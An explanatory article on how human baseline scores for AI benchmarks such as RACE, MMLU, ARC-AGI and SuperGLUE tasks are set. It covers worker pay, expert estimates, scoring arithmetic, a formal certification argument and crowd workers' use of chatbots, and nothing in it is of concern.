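They also argue that CB's labels follow patterns that models can learn but that confuse people. If someone says "I don't think they should abolish it", the label treats "they should abolish it" as false, although not believing something is weaker than believing the opposite. But people who say this usually mean that they oppose abolishing it, and the workers' score of 95.8 suggests that the labels confused few of them.

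The Copenhagen check tested with 25 participants whether WiC's examples were clear enough for people to judge without definitions. WiC's makers, who had taken their sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, believed they were. The participants split 14 to 11 on whether "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", and the majority disagreed with the stored answer. On two of the three questions where the majority agreed with the stored answer, 9 of the 25 disagreed with it. Declerck and colleagues do not say how they chose the questions, and the result can't explain a model's victory because WiC is one of the tasks on which people were still ahead.

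### Did low pay make people lose?

If low pay lowered people's scores, as Declerck and colleagues suggest, models should have their largest leads on the worst-paid tasks. The table shows the pay and results for all eight tasks, with the best score on each among the five leading models in their comparison. RTE, which was also part of GLUE, involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

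| Task | Hourly pay | Source of the human score | People | Best model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | not stated | four workers combined | 81.8 | 89.6 | +7.8 |
| ReCoRD | $3.60 | one worker per question | 91.7 | 96.4 | +4.7 |
| BoolQ | $23.75 | vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 | +3.4 |
| CB | $23.75 | vote of five | 95.8 | 98.6 | +2.8 |
| RTE | $17 | vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 | +2.4 |
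| COPA | $23.75 | vote of five | 100.0 | 99.4 | −0.6 |
| WSC | $23.75 | vote of five | 100.0 | 98.6 | −1.4 |
| WiC | not stated | average of individuals | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |

Differences in pay can't explain all the variation in the gap between model and human scores. The two widest leads are on the task with the lowest pay rate and a task whose rate is unknown, but the four tasks that paid $23.75 range from a model lead of 3.4 points to a human lead of 1.4. That 4.8-point spread is about as large as the whole gap on ReCoRD.

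ReCoRD is the strongest case for the explanation. The reader gets a news passage and a sentence with a name missing, and picks the name. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, report the $3.60 rate for workers who spent at least 30 seconds checking each question. The researchers kept a test question only if two workers had both answered it correctly, then used one more worker's answer to calculate the human score. No vote among workers could correct that person's mistakes, but the test included only questions that other workers had already answered correctly.

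Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the human errors and found that most workers had narrowed down the possible names but could not choose one. Often two names fit equally well unless the reader already knew the story. Higher pay would not have helped workers much with those questions, but a model trained on a lot of news might have had the story in its training data.

There is no pay figure to test for MultiRC, which has the widest lead. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, recruited their four native English speakers through MTurk. With only four people, one careless worker could have lowered the score noticeably. The contradictory labels could also have lowered it, however much the workers earned.

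BoolQ's workers were well paid by MTurk standards and scored 3.4 points below the best model, but that gap is within the sampling error, so the result doesn't show that models beat well-paid people. Low pay may have lowered human scores on ReCoRD, MultiRC or both. Testing this would require giving the same questions to similar workers at different pay rates, which none of these teams did.

Declerck and colleagues tested people on only the six questions in Copenhagen. They conclude that there is "no real evidence" of superhuman performance, but concede that their criticisms do not show that people are better. Without results from a fair comparison, they write, "we cannot even claim the opposite".

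## RACE, MMLU and ARC-AGI: how the score changes with the people tested

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. That verdict depends heavily on who was tested to set the baseline. The Berkeley researchers outscored the crowd by nearly four points on SQuAD, and linguistics students did so by about five on GLUE's grammar task. The gap is much wider on three other well-known tests. RACE is a reading test built from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. All scores are percentages.

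| Test | Crowd workers | Stronger reference | A model in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.3 | 94.5 | 73.5 (Tencent, 2019) |
| MMLU | 34.5 | 89.8 | 43.9 (OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2 | 97 and 98 | 76 and 88 (preview of OpenAI's o3, 2024) |

Every model in the last column is superhuman if crowd workers are the standard, and none is by the stronger reference.

### RACE: a ceiling that nobody scored

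The crowd score on RACE comes from 100 passages with five questions each, half from middle-school exams and half from high-school exams. The researchers admitted only workers with Amazon's Masters status, and two workers answered each question. Workers received $1 per high-school passage for reading about 350 words, answering five four-option questions, and classifying each question by the kind of reasoning it needed. A worker who took ten minutes per passage would earn $6 an hour.

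The researchers doubted that every worker had read the long passages carefully, so they also estimated a ceiling. They checked questions themselves and judged that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer. *RACE* calls this figure the ceiling of human performance. It is the score of a hypothetical reader who answers every valid question correctly. The workers had marked 5.8% of their questions as ambiguous or unanswerable, close to the 5.5% that the researchers rejected, so the ceiling looks about right. Neither the workers' score nor the ceiling shows how the teenagers who take these exams would do.

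*Option Comparison Network for Multiple-choice Reading Comprehension* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2019), by a team at Tencent, presented an ensemble that scored 73.5. The team described it as the first model to surpass MTurk workers on the whole dataset, but acknowledged a large gap to the ceiling.

Even the win over the workers depends on some odd arithmetic. Workers scored 85.1 on the middle-school questions and 69.4 on the high-school ones. The test set has 1,436 middle-school questions and 3,498 high-school questions, so the workers' overall score should be

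(1,436 × 85.1 + 3,498 × 69.4) / 4,934 ≈ 74.0

The workers' published score of 73.3 matches a weighting in which high-school questions count for exactly three quarters of the total, while the model's 73.5 is based on the true proportions. Under the true proportions, the workers scored half a point higher than the model. Both this lead and the model's published lead of 0.2 points are small compared with the sampling error in the workers' score, which is roughly two points.

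### MMLU: an expert score that is partly a guess

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 questions ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25%, and "unspecialized" MTurk workers scored 34.5%. The sentence that reports the workers' score doesn't say how many there were or what they were paid. Higher pay might have made them more careful, but pay can't have been the main problem, because some questions require specialist knowledge. For example, one describes a patient's blood tests after thyroid surgery and asks which vessel the surgeon damaged.

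The 89.8% for experts is an estimate. For exams with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, which is around 87% on the US medical licensing exams. For the rest they made "an educated guess". The result describes someone in the top 5% of candidates in law, medicine, physics and dozens of other subjects at once, and surely no such person exists.

When MMLU came out, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, already higher than the crowd workers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the best models still needed substantial improvements to reach expert level, and didn't call GPT-3's result superhuman. Google also used the expert figure in December 2023, when it announced that Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts on MMLU with 90.0%. That score was 0.2 points above the expert figure, which is partly guesswork. Models now score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level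 academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which puts them above both human figures.

### ARC-AGI: the average person, or anyone at all

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one. The test-taker works out the rule and draws the answer for a new grid. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 and designed them to need no special knowledge.

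In an early study, *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested 95 MTurk workers on ARC. They paid $7.50, plus a possible $1 bonus, for a session that took 41 minutes on average. Each worker tried ten of 40 puzzles, with three attempts at each. The workers scored 83.8% on average, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. But the puzzles were easy by ARC's standards. The team drew them from the public training set and left out those with large answer grids. A program that had won a 2020 contest with about 21% on the hidden test scored 57.5% on these 40.

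*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) then covered all 800 public puzzles with 1,729 MTurk workers, with ten to twelve people per puzzle on average. Workers earned $10, again with a $1 bonus, for sessions that averaged 23 to 29 minutes, or over $20 an hour. They averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the evaluation workers quit early, and depending on how they would have done, the true evaluation average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%.

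That average hides a wide spread. A third of the workers solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles, or 98.8%, which is good evidence that the puzzles are fair but isn't the score of any person. Suppose that each worker has only a 30% chance of solving some puzzle. The chance that at least one of ten workers solves it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

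So a puzzle that defeats most people will still usually count as solvable.

The figures of 97% and 98% in the table belong to two individuals who tried the hidden puzzles, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000. Chollet and colleagues write that it surpassed "the nominal human baseline". It was above the MTurk average and below both individuals. (The workers had solved public puzzles, which are generally easier than the hidden ones, so their average on o3's puzzles might have been lower still.)

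For the second version of ARC-AGI, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people from many occupations in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, or at least $77 an hour, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Even so, only 75% of attempts on the final set succeeded when averaged by puzzle, and 66% when counted by individual test grid. This suggests that an average in the 60s or 70s need not be a sign of careless workers. Because the new puzzles are harder, though, the results can't show whether pay affected the earlier scores.

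Chollet and colleagues also report that people solved 100% of the puzzles in the new version. The figure was guaranteed, because they had kept only puzzles that at least two people solved.

The third version consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, while leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the model score is out of date.

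The two figures are also on different scales. The human 100% measures whether people finished the games, while the models' score depends on how many actions they take compared with first-time human players. A model that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the human reference as an upper median, so many of the people tested would also score below 100%. Someone who took 50% more actions than the reference would get 1/1.5² ≈ 44% on that level. On a common scale, people would probably still have been far ahead in March, but not by a hundred to one.

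Human and AI scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI are hard to compare because people and models may have had different amounts of practice. People in these studies got a short tutorial. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. It cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the correct color for each number in the puzzle data even though the prompt didn't include the color code.

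### A formal argument for the models

Baselines can make people look better than they are, as well as worse. If people wrote the answer key, a model loses a point whenever it is right and they were wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a way to show, without knowing any of the true answers, that a model beats the people who labeled the data.

Suppose that annotators i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when they make the same mistake. Therefore

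P(agree) ≥ P(both right) = P(i right | j right) × pⱼ

Xu and colleagues assume that annotators tend to be right on the same items, so that i is at least as likely to be right when j is. This is plausible, because some items are easier for everybody. It follows that

P(agree) ≥ pᵢ × pⱼ

If two annotators each have the same probability p of being right, then p² ≤ P(agree). Annotators who agree 81% of the time can therefore be right at most √0.81 = 90% of the time.

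Xu and colleagues use the model's score against the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote, as a minimum for the model's true accuracy. This assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than to repeat the mistake. Under that assumption, if the score is above the maximum for the annotators' average accuracy, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

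They applied this to SNLI and SST-2. In SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, the task is to tell positive from negative text. The confidence in the last column allows for the limited number of test items.

| Test | Annotators' maximum | Model | Model's score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.9 | OpenAI's first GPT | 89.9 | 93% |
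| SNLI | 87.9 | SemBERT | 91.9 | 99.99% |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | BERT | 94.9 | none |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | StructBERT | 97.1 | 62% |

On a version of the sentiment task with five grades instead of two, no model came close to the maximum.

The strength of SemBERT's result depends on how the annotators' maximum accuracy is calculated. When annotators differ in accuracy, the proof works only if the average over pairs includes each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues left those pairs out to get a lower maximum, but that maximum can be wrong. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. Without the self-pairs, their average accuracy could be at most √0.6 ≈ 77%, but it is actually 80%. Including the self-pairs raises the annotators' maximum on SNLI to 90.4. SemBERT still scores above this,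 but the confidence in its result, calculated by the same method, drops to about 70%. The first GPT scores below the new maximum.

The assumption about the model is harder to accept. A model trained on labels from similar annotators can learn their shared mistakes, and it gains a point each time it repeats one. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on two artificial tasks, in which MTurk workers and models had to find the most common color or shape in an image. Both assumptions held, but a rule determined the true labels in those tasks, rather than people's opinions. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions again wherever a small set of reliable answers can be collected.

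Even a sound certificate would show only that the model beats the average of the particular people who labeled the data, not that it beats their majority vote, let alone experts.

### When the crowd uses chatbots

A crowd baseline is useful only if people did the work themselves. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarize medical research. That task involved writing, so the estimate may not apply to multiple-choice questions, although those are even easier to paste into a chatbot.

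The crowd scores for RACE, MMLU and the first ARC study are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. For a newer baseline, the direction of the error depends on whether the chatbot is better than the worker. Suppose that somebody repeated the MMLU test today and a third of the workers pasted the questions into a model that scores 90%. The "human" score would rise from 34.5% to

(2/3) × 34.5 + (1/3) × 90 = 53%

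On ARC in 2024, workers who cheated by using AI would have lowered the human score. LeGris and colleagues list an elaborate system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles in two attempts, while the workers solved 60.2%.

Majority voting makes the problem worse, because three workers who consult the same chatbot will often give the same wrong answer and outvote two who read the question. The benchmark would then compare one model with another. Testing people in a supervised room, as Chollet and colleagues did, largely avoids this but costs more than $100 per person.

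### What benchmark builders report now

Some recent benchmarks publish much more detail about their human scores. *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, lists the results of all five of its annotators on the same 300 questions. They range from 84.3% to 86.7%, so no single careless annotator pulled down the average of 85.3%. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers, and reports a separate average for each group, so it doesn't have to choose one group to represent humans. Its full set of 14,381 questions was too long for anyone to complete, so participants answered 153 questions, chosen to match the full set's range of difficulty, in sessions of up to five hours.

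*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would make some of this routine. It calls for details of who took part and how, and of any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. Testers who have no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and give another point of comparison. The standard is partly a response to company reports that place a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. MMLU's description of its 34.5% baseline would need several more sentences to comply. But the standard covers only reporting, so a team could comply by honestly describing a poor baseline.

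In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google instead looked for questions that are easy for people but that leading models still get wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They selected questions for what they call Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value, meaning that a question should be easy to explain, straightforward to solve, and surprising when a leading model gets it wrong.

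These three criteria are a reasonable way to find easy questions, but they don't require measuring how often people answer correctly. That matters because the test requires consistency. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. People make mistakes too, and someone who gets 97% of such questions right, with errors at random, would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A fair comparison would hold people to the same standard of consistency on the same groups of questions.
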